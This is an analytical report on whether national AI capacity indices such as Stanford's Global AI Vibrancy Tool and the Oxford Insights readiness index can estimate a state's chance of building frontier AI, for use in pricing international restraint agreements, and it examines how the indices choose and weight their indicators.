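# National AI capacity indices and whether they can estimate a state's chance of reaching the AI frontier

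## Why a negotiator would want a number for a state's AI prospects

A national AI capacity index scores and ranks countries by the strength of their AI sectors. Its publisher collects figures for each country on inputs and outputs such as research papers, private investment and supercomputers, puts them on a common scale and combines them into one score. Well-known examples are Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the Global AI Index from the British news company Tortoise Media and the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Their usual readers are policymakers and business leaders comparing countries.

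A diplomat might use these indices for a different purpose, to estimate a state's chance of building the most advanced AI. Under several proposals for international AI agreements, one group of states would offer another chips, access to AI models, money or security guarantees in exchange for a promise not to build such AI themselves. How much to offer depends partly on how likely the other state was to succeed, since a promise not to do something it could never have done is worth little. The indices are public and cover dozens of countries or more, and at first sight they seem to provide that estimate.

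### The bargain and who has proposed it

The model for such deals is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most states gave up nuclear weapons under it, and its preamble promised all parties the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a study of technology races, describes the exchange as "some technology sharing in return for some restraint" and asks whether states racing for other technologies might make a similar deal.

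*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out a version for AI. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group of states that regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and keep non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems. Recipient states could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, support for building domestic expertise, and cash. States that broke the rules would risk losing access to advanced chips and software. Members could still develop advanced AI under common safety standards, so many of them would be agreeing only to regulate AI and cooperate on export controls, which is a smaller concession than agreeing not to develop it.

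*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, offers a purer case of payment for restraint. It sketches a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that once ran the world's communications satellites. Countries that stay outside the project but agree to stop training frontier models would be "in good standing". They would receive cheap, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a commitment that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity. All other outsiders would lose AI-related trade. The draft treaty text sets the threshold at training runs of 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model).

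The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, wants a stricter arrangement. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has a prohibition that starts at 10^24 FLOP and also binds the United States and China. Other states would join partly because they also fear extinction, and partly for security and access to AI infrastructure, since only parties may own or run the chips under the treaty's supervision. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team added technical assistance and cost-sharing for poorer members, and import bans on AI services from countries that stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a similar scheme in which an international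 organisation certifies states, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

A negotiator has to decide whether to pay any state other than the two leaders, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–Chinese halt without global enforcement would last only until the next closest actor caught up, probably a couple of years. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, and concludes that mid-sized economies probably face insurmountable barriers to frontier development on their own. These findings can both be right if only a few states have a real chance of catching up, and the negotiator then needs to know which states those are and how good their chances are.

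### The simplest pricing rule

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, put the seller's reasoning in words: if the offer is credible, a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits than by entering a risky winner-takes-all race. The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose that a state which tries to reach the frontier ends up with something worth V to it with probability p, and with nothing otherwise. Trying is then worth p × V on average, and a state that cares only about averages should accept that sum for not trying:

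restraint price = p × V

If V is $100 billion, the price is $1 billion at p = 1% and $5 billion at p = 5%. Two analysts who both call the state's chances slim could therefore differ by $4 billion on the price. For comparison, the UN Secretary-General asked in February 2026 for $3 billion for a global fund to help developing countries gain access to AI (UN News, 2026), though that would be development aid, with no restraint required in return. The same four-point difference matters far less for a strong candidate, since moving from 50% to 54% raises the price by only 8%. The rule is therefore most sensitive to error at low probabilities, where most states fall.

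The buyer also needs p. If the coalition would suffer a loss L should the state succeed, preventing the attempt is worth p × L to the coalition. When both sides use the same p, a deal is possible whenever L exceeds V, however small p is. When they disagree about p, the deal can fail even though both would gain from it. Suppose V is $100 billion and L is $300 billion. A state that puts its chances at 5% will ask for at least $5 billion, but a coalition that puts them at 1% will pay at most $3 billion. If both accepted 1%, they could agree on a price between $1 billion and $3 billion, and if both accepted 5%, on one between $5 billion and $15 billion. The state also has a reason to overstate p, and the coalition has a reason to understate it. These problems make an agreed input appealing, meaning a number from a named source that the parties accept in advance for use in a formula.

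The rule leaves out several considerations. A careful negotiator would subtract the cost of trying. A risk-averse government would accept less than p × V if the payment were certain. Partial success would justify a higher payment, because a programme that falls short still leaves a country with engineers, data centres and a second-rank model. Prestige and security are harder to include. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that puts it permanently in second place. No obvious value of V captures an objection to ranking second. *Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly argues that any state asked to give up its own advanced AI programme may demand a share of power, such as a say over the leading models, because the payer could later break its word.

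Compensating a state with chips and know-how adds a complication, because they raise its chances if it later defects. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep the computing hardware and the models. The coalition may therefore increase the same p for which it compensated the state.

### What the probability is a probability of

So far p has meant "chance of success", which is too vague for a contract. The frontier is the capability level of the world's best AI models at a given time. A state's frontier odds are the probability that it would control a frontier model by a stated date if it chose to try. Each condition in this definition affects the price.

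A state's chance of acquiring an AI capability depends on the date. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, and more actors find it worth having. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability drops by a factor of three each year, which compounds to more than 200 over five years. The frontier also moves, so a state may have a high chance of matching the best models of 2026 by 2031 but only a tiny chance of matching the best models of 2031. Frontier odds, as defined here, refer to the best models at the stated date. A coalition that fears one specific capability, such as help with biological weapons, would care more about a fixed level, so the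 two sides would have to write down whether they were pricing the chance of reaching that level or the frontier odds.

Control means that the state, or companies answerable to it, can decide how to train and use the model, and that no foreign government can switch it off. A country that rents access from an American company lacks this control, as does one that only hosts a foreign company's data centre. Dennis and colleagues use a looser test, defining "frontier AI states" as countries that host companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models. In January 2025 these were primarily the United States and China, while companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also trying to reach that level.

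The condition "if it chose to try" separates ability from intention. A state with a 5% chance of success if it tries, but only a 10% chance of trying, has a 0.5% unconditional chance of reaching the frontier. With V at $100 billion, using the unconditional probability lowers the price from $5 billion to $500 million. If the coalition uses the conditional probability, it pays for options that many states would never have used. Using the unconditional one costs less, but it rewards any government that announces a programme it does not mean to carry out. Intentions are hard to observe and easy to fake, which is a reason to prefer the conditional probability despite its higher cost.

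A state's chances depend heavily on whether it can buy chips, and the coalition making the offer may control the supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to bar advanced chip imports for any state without a certified system of frontier regulation. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. If that threat is credible, an outsider's odds fall towards zero, and the coalition would need to offer it very little in return for restraint. The state would want its odds estimated for an open chip market. Each assumption favours one side, and negotiators cannot use a record of past AI activity to choose between them.

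### What an index offers instead

The published rankings contain no probability of this kind. Each is a composite index, a single score that combines many measurements of a country. Each measurement, such as the number of AI patents granted in a year, is called an indicator. The publisher groups related indicators into pillars, scores each pillar, and then combines the pillar scores. A weight sets how much an indicator or pillar counts in the total. Because indicators have different units, such as patents and dollars, the publisher must rescale them to a common range, usually 0 to 100, before combining them. This step is called normalisation.

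Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, set out these steps for the Stanford index. They normalise with the formula

normalised value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

where the lowest and highest values come from all the countries in the comparison. A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and the final score is the weighted average of the pillars.

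A toy index with two countries and two indicators illustrates the procedure. The research pillar contains only patents and the infrastructure pillar contains only supercomputers, so each pillar's score is the normalised value of its one indicator.

| Country | AI patents | Research score | Supercomputers | Infrastructure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

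If research has a weight of 6 and infrastructure a weight of 4, country A scores (6 × 100 + 4 × 0) ÷ 10 = 60, and country B scores 40.

Country B scores zero for research because its 300 patents are the fewer of the two countries', not because it does no research. If a third country with 100 patents and 20 supercomputers entered the comparison, B's research score would rise to 25 and its total to 55, although nothing in B had changed. A payment tied directly to the score would also rise. Nor is A's 60 a 60% chance of anything, since the calculation specifies no event, date or test of control. Estimating a state's chance of reaching the frontier from such a score takes a further step, which the index does not supply.

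### How existing proposals set the amounts

None of the proposals described above uses an AI ranking to decide what a state should receive, and neither does the closest government practice. Using an index to set a state's compensation for restraint is hypothetical.

O'Keefe gives no formula and wants the recipient states to lead in saying which benefits would attract them. The government precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control exports of advanced chips. It sorted the world into close allies, countries under arms embargo and a large middle group (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), buyers outside the close allies could obtain the equivalent of up to 50,000 advanced chips per country, beyond what specially approved operators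 could import. A government could double that cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States. The rule therefore offered chips in exchange for commitments, but those commitments did not include giving up frontier AI, and the standard cap did not depend on a country's AI prospects. The legal database AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* entry now lists the rule as defunct.

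Forethought's formula reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing and divides half of that equally among them and half by population. France and Thailand each have roughly 70 million people, so they would receive nearly the same share if both stayed outside the project and followed its rules. But France was home to companies pursuing frontier AI in early 2025, and Thailand was not on the list compiled by Dennis and colleagues.

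## What the main AI country indices measure

The published rankings distinguish France from Thailand. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) ranked France second and Thailand 34th among 195 governments in the latest Oxford Insights index. Fattorini and colleagues, using Stanford's figures for 2023, ranked France sixth among 36 countries and did not include Thailand. These differences may not reflect the two countries' chances of reaching the frontier, because none of the publishers set out to measure what a country needs to build a frontier model.

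Five indices are the likeliest candidates for an agreed input.

| Index | Publisher | Subject | Countries | Indicators | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | AI activity in a country | 36 (2024 edition) | 42 in 2024, reportedly 23 scored in 2025 | November 2025 |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media | AI implementation, innovation and investment | 83 | 122 | 2024 |
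| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | Governments' ability to use AI for public benefit | 195 | 69 | 2025, corrected January 2026 |
| AI Preparedness Index | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Economies' preparedness to adopt AI | 174 | 29 | 2024 |
| Global AI Innovation Index | Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) | AI innovation and development | 46 | 41 | July 2026 |

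The country and indicator numbers for the Tortoise and IMF indices come from a comparison by Fattorini and colleagues. They caution that some publishers count a total and its per-person version as two indicators, so Tortoise's 122 indicators may not contain four times as much information as the IMF's 29. Publishers of other rankings are also moving into the field. IMD, a Swiss business school, published its *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* in November 2026. The ranking was previously called the World Digital Competitiveness Ranking, and the new title does not by itself make it a measure of AI capacity.

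An indicator bears directly on a country's chance of reaching the frontier if it counts something a developer needs for a frontier training run, mainly advanced chips, electricity, money and experienced researchers, or if it measures how good the country's existing models are. Other indicators may still correlate with success, since rich countries with strong universities tend to have more of everything, but that correlation needs separate evidence.

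### Three indices of AI activity

Stanford's tool measures "vibrancy", which Fattorini and colleagues define as "the level of activity, development, and impact of AI technologies within a country". They built it to help policymakers, companies and the public compare national progress. They preferred indicators specific to AI over general ones such as internet use or the number of science graduates. The 2024 edition has eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure.

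Only a handful of its 42 indicators pass the test. The closest is the number of notable machine-learning models, from the research group Epoch AI's database. American developers produced 61 such models in 2023 and Chinese developers 15. But this is a count, so a country with five modest models scores higher than one with a single model that matches the world's best. The separate count of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, has the same weakness.

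The investment indicator covers private money that goes to AI startups. It leaves out what Google or Meta spend from their own revenue on data centres and training. It would also leave out a national programme funded by a finance ministry, which is a likely route for a state trying to reach the frontier. For hardware, Stanford counts a country's supercomputers on the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines and adds up their speed. Owners submit benchmark results to the list voluntarily, and companies have little reason to do so for the private clusters on which they train their best models. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the tool lacks a measure of data-centre availability.

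The semiconductor export indicator covers diodes, transistors, photosensitive devices and their parts. This includes solar cells but excludes AI processors, which are integrated circuits and have a separate customs heading. The talent indicators are more relevant, but most are shares and ratios drawn from LinkedIn profiles. They depend on how many of a country's AI workers use the site, and they do not distinguish a researcher who has run a large training project from an analyst who lists machine learning as a skill.

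Papers, citations and patents are harder to classify. They show that a country has researchers, but most AI research needs far less computing power than a frontier model, and leading companies keep some of their methods secret. In 2023 China granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States but produced about a quarter as many notable models. Many of the other indicators have no direct bearing on whether a country can reach the frontier: AI degree programmes in English, the gender balance of AI workers, AI laws passed, and the tone of social media posts about AI. Britain's parliamentary proceedings had the most mentions of AI in 2023, but that count doesn't distinguish support for AI from opposition to it.

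Stanford also publishes three narrower scores. One of them, the Innovation Index, uses 15 indicators on research and infrastructure and leaves out laws, opinion data and investment figures. For 2023, the United States scored 79.20 and China 53.08, with India third and Japan fourth at 16.96. This score would be more useful to a negotiator than the headline one, but 11 of its 15 indicators still cover things like papers, patents, software projects and internet speed.

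The most recent edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), extends the data to 2024 and uses fewer indicators. According to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the ranking now uses 23 indicators in seven pillars. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the new scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India, but still describes 42 indicators, perhaps because the tool displays more than it scores. In June 2026, the tool's own page still described the older design, with data that stop at 2023. An agreement that uses the Stanford index would therefore have to name the edition.

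The Vibrancy Tool, which ranks countries, is different from Stanford's better-known AI Index, an annual report that publishes data without ranking them. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has nine chapters on topics ranging from research and technical performance to public opinion. The full text, *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026), lists the Vibrancy Tool as a supplement, alongside the raw data.

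The report is in some ways more useful than the 2024 tool for estimating a state's chance of reaching the frontier. It compares the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The top American model scored 1,503 points in 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464. The tool's 42 indicators include no such direct comparison of the best systems. The report also has data-centre counts by country and more recent investment figures, which show $285.88 billion for the United States in 2025 and $12.41 billion for China.

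But its data need the same care as the tool's. Stanford HAI counts 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China by 2025 and 41 in North America, while *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* puts the United States far ahead of China in total computing capacity. Both can be right, because the count excludes purely private machines and does not reflect the size of those it includes. A negotiator who used the count alone would rank the two leading countries in the wrong order.

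Tortoise's Global AI Index is broader than Stanford's index. It scores 83 countries on implementation, innovation and investment, with indicators on research, development, talent, infrastructure and the environment in which AI companies operate. Fattorini and colleagues note that it includes general measures, such as a country's total public spending on research, which they excluded from their own tool. The indicators on talent, infrastructure and development are relevant to a state's chance of reaching the frontier to the extent that they count AI specialists, advanced hardware and models. General research budgets and the business environment are only indirectly relevant. Fattorini and colleagues also report that the data behind the index are not publicly available, which is a practical drawback for an agreed input because a state that disputed its score could not recompute it.

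ISTIC, a research institute under China's Ministry of Science and Technology, produces its index with Peking University. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the seventh annual round scored 46 countries on 41 indicators under five headings: basic support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and applications, and international cooperation. ISTIC says the index aims to show the global pattern of AI development and each country's strengths and weaknesses. The United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49, and the third-placed country scored about 20 points below China. The gap between the two leaders narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025.

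Several of ISTIC's indicators are close to what a frontier developer needs. One is a country's total AI computing capacity, which is closer to the requirements of a training run than a count of supercomputers is. Others cover high-impact machine-learning models and AI venture capital. China trails on computing capacity, and the gap in venture capital has widened. The gap in total score has narrowed despite this, which the article attributes to improvements in data-centre provision, patents per person, high-impact models and open-source activity. Of these, the data centres and the models bear directly on frontier capability, while patents per person and open-source activity are much weaker evidence of it. The indicators under the headings on applications and international cooperation are even less closely related to it.

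### Readiness, preparedness and actual use

Activity indices include the building of models, whereas the indices from Oxford Insights and the IMF mostly concern how well a country could use AI, whoever built it. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025), a survey of the field, puts both in a group called "AI development & adoption", together with Stanford's ranking. That label combines two abilities that a restraint bargain has to separate, because a state that promises not to develop frontier models may still deploy other people's, and under most of the proposed deals it would receive help to do so. The *AI Competitiveness Framework* from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, names the two separately, giving examples of signals of competitiveness in AI "development and deployment".

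Oxford Insights, which advises governments on public services and technology, publishes an index that used to assess how ready governments were to put AI into those services. For the 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues asked a broader question instead: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They use 69 indicators grouped into six pillars: policy capacity (national strategy and the resources behind it), governance (rules and principles), AI infrastructure (computing power, supporting technology and data), public sector adoption (the government's own use of AI), development and diffusion (the maturity of the AI industry and the supply of skilled people), and resilience (the management of social and security risks). The 2025 edition was still the latest on the firm's website in late October 2026.

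Only the "infrastructure" and "development and diffusion" pillars bear on a state's chance of reaching the frontier, and they do so only in part. According to *Data Critique*, a page on a UCLA website, the firm based the 2024 edition's infrastructure score on the Top500 list and on indices of telecommunications, internet access and mobile coverage. Those indices cover services that help citizens use AI but do little for a training run. The policy pillar is less relevant still. Egypt and Serbia both score 100 on it and Switzerland scores 39, although Switzerland is well ahead of both on the other two pillars.

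China is the clearest test of what the index measures. It ranked sixth in the December 2025 edition, with a score of 75.55 (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*). Oxford Insights then found incorrect scores in that edition and replaced it in January 2026 with a corrected version, which ranks China eighth, below countries including France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, South Korea, Germany and Singapore. Either rank would be absurd as an estimate of frontier odds, because China is the only country that competes closely with the United States.

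The pillar scores largely explain this result. China ranks second, behind the United States, on both infrastructure (78.36) and development and diffusion (74.67). Its overall score is lowered by public sector adoption, where it scores 49.02, compared with 73.11 for Bhutan, which ranks 101st overall. China's low score may be a fair measure of AI use in public administration but have no bearing on whether Chinese companies can train a frontier model.

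Missing information may also explain part of the shortfall. Iida and colleagues think China's rank "likely understates its true capabilities", because the government discloses little about its programmes and outsiders have limited access to data on what it has deployed. This kind of error is awkward for a payment formula, since a government could receive a low score for being secretive as well as for being weak.

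France shows the opposite problem, even for someone who only wants to know about AI use. Iida and colleagues give it 97.18 points for public sector adoption, one of the highest scores in the world. In February 2026 the research firm Public First published a separate index of AI adoption in government for the Center for Data Innovation, with sponsorship from Google. Min (2026) reported that France came last in that index and that nearly half of its public servants had never used AI at work. ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) explains that government strategies do not automatically turn into everyday practice.

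The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The Oxford Insights pillar covers whether digital policy encourages experiments with AI and whether the government can deliver services online, and France does well on both. Public First looked at the experience of public servants, including the conditions that help them use AI. A country can have excellent online services even if its civil servants rarely use chatbots. A pillar with "adoption" in its title may not measure how many people use the technology.

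The IMF's AI Preparedness Index covers the whole economy rather than just the government. IMF staff introduced it in 2024 with a study of generative AI and the future of work. Fattorini and colleagues describe it as a measure of readiness for AI adoption across strategic areas. The IMF groups its indicators under four headings: digital infrastructure; human capital and labour-market policies; innovation and economic integration; and regulation and ethics. Skilled workers and research spending would help a frontier project a little, while labour-market policy and digital regulation affect how smoothly an economy absorbs AI. A country could score well under all four headings while relying entirely on foreign models.

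If the coalition's offer includes subsidised access to models, readiness and preparedness scores may help a negotiator estimate what that access is worth to a state, because a government that can put the models to work will benefit more. The scores are poor evidence of the state's chance of reaching the frontier. Oxford Insights' chief executive makes a similar distinction in the 2025 edition of its index, predicting a clearer split between a handful of "model makers" and the many "model takers" that manage AI's effects on their societies.

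### Totals and per-person scores

Users of Stanford's index can rank countries by totals or by figures adjusted for population, and the choice changes which country leads. On totals for 2023, the United States came first with 70.06 points, followed by China with 40.17 and the United Kingdom with 27.21. After adjusting for population, Luxembourg came first with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Luxembourg, which has about 700,000 inhabitants, is not in the top ten on totals.

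National totals are the right starting point for estimating a country's chance of reaching the frontier, because a training run needs the same computing power whatever the country's population. Suppose a frontier run needs 100,000 advanced chips. A country of 700,000 people with 1,400 chips has two chips per thousand people, while a country of 350 million with 350,000 chips has one. The small country has twice as many chips per person but only about 1% of the chips it needs for the run, while the large country has more than three times what it needs.

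Many indicators are rates, so choosing totals does not remove the problem. Stanford's Economic Competitiveness Index for 2023 puts Luxembourg third with 26.25 points, just behind China with 27.09. Fattorini and colleagues attribute this to indicators such as the AI hiring rate, the share of AI specialists among LinkedIn members and the net inflow of people with AI skills. Luxembourg ranks in the top three on each. A few hundred specialists moving to a small financial centre can raise all three, but they would make little difference to the world's supply of people who can train frontier models.

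The ISTIC index also mixes the two kinds of figure, scoring patents per person but computing capacity as a total. Tortoise offers both an absolute ranking and one adjusted for size, so an agreement that used its index would have to specify which. Oxford Insights and the IMF each publish a single ranking, which suits their purpose because how well a government or an economy can use AI can be assessed for a country of any size.

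Per-capita rates can matter to a small state's chances. A dense cluster of specialists could make it an attractive partner in a joint project, and a wealthy government can buy hardware or recruit abroad. The United Arab Emirates came fifth on Stanford's totals for 2023, despite having a much smaller population than any of the four countries above it. But the totals already include the money, chips and researchers such a state has, and will include others once it acquires them.

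### Location and control

Stanford mostly defines its indicators by location, such as the number of models, patents or supercomputers "in a given country". But a state's chance of reaching the frontier depends on control, and even a perfect count of the chips and models on its territory would not show who can decide how to use them.

Google DeepMind is the standard example of a company that is hard to credit to one country. When explaining why the United Kingdom ranks third, Fattorini and colleagues mention that it hosts the company, a leader in AI research, and note that Google owns it. DeepMind's researchers and offices in London are part of British AI activity, so it is fair to count them in an index of vibrancy. However, the British government does not own DeepMind's models and could not direct Google to train a new one for it. If the US government ordered Google to stop frontier development,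 the London laboratory would have to stop too.

In that event, Britain would keep its people, including some of the world's most experienced AI researchers, whom a national programme could try to hire. An estimate of Britain's frontier odds should therefore give weight to the researchers and leave out the models. An index that records only location cannot separate the two. By contrast, Mistral, one of Europe's best-known developers of language models, has its headquarters in France and is not a subsidiary of an American company. Stanford's 2023 ranking nevertheless puts France three places below the United Kingdom, and its method does not adjust for the difference in ownership.

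Foreign investment creates a different mismatch, between who owns a data centre and who controls it. Iida and colleagues describe the Stargate Project, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle, Nvidia and MGX that has pledged up to $500 billion for AI infrastructure and has begun building in Texas. The shares held by SoftBank, a Japanese company, and MGX, an Emirati investment company, give Japan and the Emirates a financial interest in the data centres but no means of using them against the wishes of the US government. Location is therefore a better guide than ownership to who controls these data centres, while ownership is the better guide for a data centre that an American company runs in the Gulf.

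A state can own an AI company and still depend on foreign suppliers. Saudi Arabia used its sovereign wealth fund to launch HUMAIN, a company meant to cover every layer of AI from hardware to applications. The government controls HUMAIN, but the company depends on imported chips, and the United States can refuse to license their export. China is in a stronger position because it has reduced its dependence on Western suppliers. Iida and colleagues point to Huawei's own AI chips, advances by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and more than $140 billion in state investment in semiconductors.

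Of the five indices, Oxford Insights comes closest to measuring this with its infrastructure pillar, whose description refers to computing capacity that a government and others "can rely on over the long term". Control of the chip supply appears to have little effect on the pillar's scores. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, scores 57.03 for infrastructure, close to Luxembourg's 57.65 and Thailand's 56.38. Stanford's list of 36 countries does not include Taiwan.

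## How the weights were chosen and what they do

Two publishers with identical data can give a country different scores because each chooses how much weight to give each indicator. If a state were paid for its restraint according to its score, the weights would determine how much an extra patent or supercomputer added to the payment.

### Stanford's three formulas

Fattorini and colleagues calculate the Stanford score in three steps. They first rescale every indicator with the formula given earlier, which statisticians call min-max normalisation. The result is a value x for each indicator. They then average these values within each pillar, giving each indicator a weight w between 0 and 10:

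p = sum of (w × x) ÷ sum of w

Finally, they average the pillar scores in the same way, giving each pillar a weight W between 0 and 10:

V = sum of (W × p) ÷ sum of W

V is the country's vibrancy score. Because the second and third steps divide by the sum of the weights, only relative weights matter, and doubling all of them would change nothing. The indicators in a pillar also have to share whatever the pillar is worth. To find an indicator's share of the total score, one multiplies its share of the pillar by the pillar's share of the whole. These are some of the results for the 2024 edition:

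| Indicator | Pillar | Pillar's share of total | Indicator's share of pillar | Indicator's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a national AI strategy | Policy and governance | 11.43% | 38.46% | 4.4% |
| Median internet speed | Infrastructure | 17.14% | 21.62% | 3.7% |
| Notable machine-learning models | Research and development | 28.57% | 12.86% | 3.7% |
| Gender balance of AI workers | Diversity | 2.86% | 100% | 2.9% |
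| Tone of social media posts about AI | Public opinion | 5.71% | 39.13% | 2.2% |
| Foundation models | Research and development | 28.57% | 4.29% | 1.2% |

Stanford's index gives a strategy document more weight than a country's entire output of notable models, though its team did not intend this. The team gave notable models the highest indicator weight in the most heavily weighted pillar, but that pillar's weight is split among eleven scored indicators, while the strategy's pillar has only three.

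The strategy indicator is a yes-or-no question, so a country scores either 0 or 100. Publishing a strategy therefore adds 4.4 points to the total, which equals the gap between France in sixth place and Singapore in tenth in the 2023 ranking. A country that went from no notable models to 61, the American figure for that year, would gain 3.7 points. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) criticizes AI readiness indexes for giving a distorted picture by rewarding formal strategies and patents. Stanford's tool measures activity rather than readiness, but the criticism applies to its strategy indicator.

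The indicators that bear directly on a frontier training run (notable models, foundation models, private investment, and the number and combined speed of supercomputers) make up about 17% of the total score, even on a generous reading.

### Why Stanford's team chose these weights

Four senior members of the AI Index team independently assigned weights, and the tool uses the median of their answers for each pillar and indicator. That median is the average of the middle two answers, so one person with unusual views could not move a weight very far. This is a reasonable way to combine opinions, but it does not test them against any outcome.

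Stanford's weights reflect data quality as well as the importance of the subject. When a country's figure is missing, Stanford fills the gap with the median of the other countries, so an indicator with poor coverage consists partly of guesses. The team gave a weight of zero to three indicators that covered between 33% and 39% of countries in 2023, so only 39 of the 42 indicators affect the score. It also reduced the weights of four LinkedIn indicators with 69% coverage. It gave foundation models a weight of only 3 out of 10 because the sources are mostly in English and probably miss models from some countries.

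The infrastructure pillar received a weight of 6. Fattorini and colleagues call infrastructure critical and explain that its weight is lower because measurements are missing. This caution is sensible for a public ranking. In a payment formula, however, computing power would count for less because Stanford had trouble measuring it, even though that doesn't change how much a training run needs.

These shares apply only to the 2024 edition. When Stanford cut the index to 23 indicators for the 2025 edition, it also merged its education, workforce and diversity indicators into a single talent pillar, AI Spectrum India reports. With fewer indicators, the average share rose from 2.6% to 4.3%, so some of the old percentages must have changed even if the team's opinions did not. The revision seems to have changed past results too. The 2024 edition ranked India fourth for 2023. *Stanford’s Global AI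 Vibrancy Tool 2025*, AffairsCloud's summary for Indian exam candidates, ranks it seventh for that year.

### Tortoise and the readiness indices

Tortoise assigns its main weights to seven groups of indicators. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) lists them for the 2023 edition, which covered 62 countries: research 0.26, commercial ventures 0.24, talent 0.15, development 0.14, infrastructure 0.11, operating environment 0.06 and government strategy 0.04. All the government strategy indicators together count for slightly less than Stanford's single yes-or-no question about a strategy document.

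Tortoise's rationale resembles Stanford's. It fills gaps in its data with estimates and gives less weight to the indicators with more gaps, reasoning that users can have less confidence in them. It acknowledges that its weights rest on subjective assumptions. As with Stanford, a low weight can mean that something matters little or that the data are poor, and a negotiator can't tell which from the number alone. Infrastructure has a weight of 0.11, less than half that of research, although published research can't replace the chips needed for a training run.

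The way a readiness index is divided into pillars affects how much each topic counts. Iida and colleagues divide the six Oxford Insights pillars into 14 dimensions, while the IMF index has four headings. If pillars count equally, each is worth about 17% of the Oxford Insights total and 25% of the IMF's. Public sector adoption would then count as much as AI infrastructure in the Oxford Insights index, and regulation and ethics as much as digital infrastructure in the IMF's. Even with equally weighted pillars, the Oxford Insights dimensions would have unequal weights, because 14 dimensions cannot be divided evenly among six pillars. An agreement that used either index would need to fix the weights at every level.

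### Why a weight differs from actual influence

An indicator's weight sets the most it can add to a country's score. How much the indicator contributes to differences between countries' final scores also depends on how widely they vary on that indicator.

In 2023 American AI startups received $67.22 billion in private investment and Chinese ones, in second place, $7.76 billion. Min-max normalisation gives the United States 100 points on this indicator, China at most 11.5, and the other 34 countries less than that. Since private investment makes up 3.6% of the total score, it can separate second place from last by only about 0.4 points. Having a national strategy can separate two countries by 4.4 points, more than ten times as much, although its nominal share is only slightly larger. This matters for a restraint bargain because most states that might receive payments are far behind the United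 States, and with these weights, differences in private investment among them barely affect their scores.

A yes-or-no indicator can also lose influence as more countries meet it. According to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), more than 30 countries and regions had followed Canada in publishing a national AI strategy by December 2020. Once nearly every country in the comparison has one, the few without a strategy lose 4.4 points, and the indicator does not distinguish the rest.

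Putting indicators on a common scale does not solve this. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), a ranking from the UN's intellectual property agency, rescales all 78 of its indicators to a range from 0 to 100 to help each contribute to the total. But scores on different indicators can still be spread very differently within that range, as with the investment figures. An index-maker could take logarithms first, so that every tenfold increase counted the same. That would separate the smaller investors from one another but shrink the gap between the United States and everyone else.

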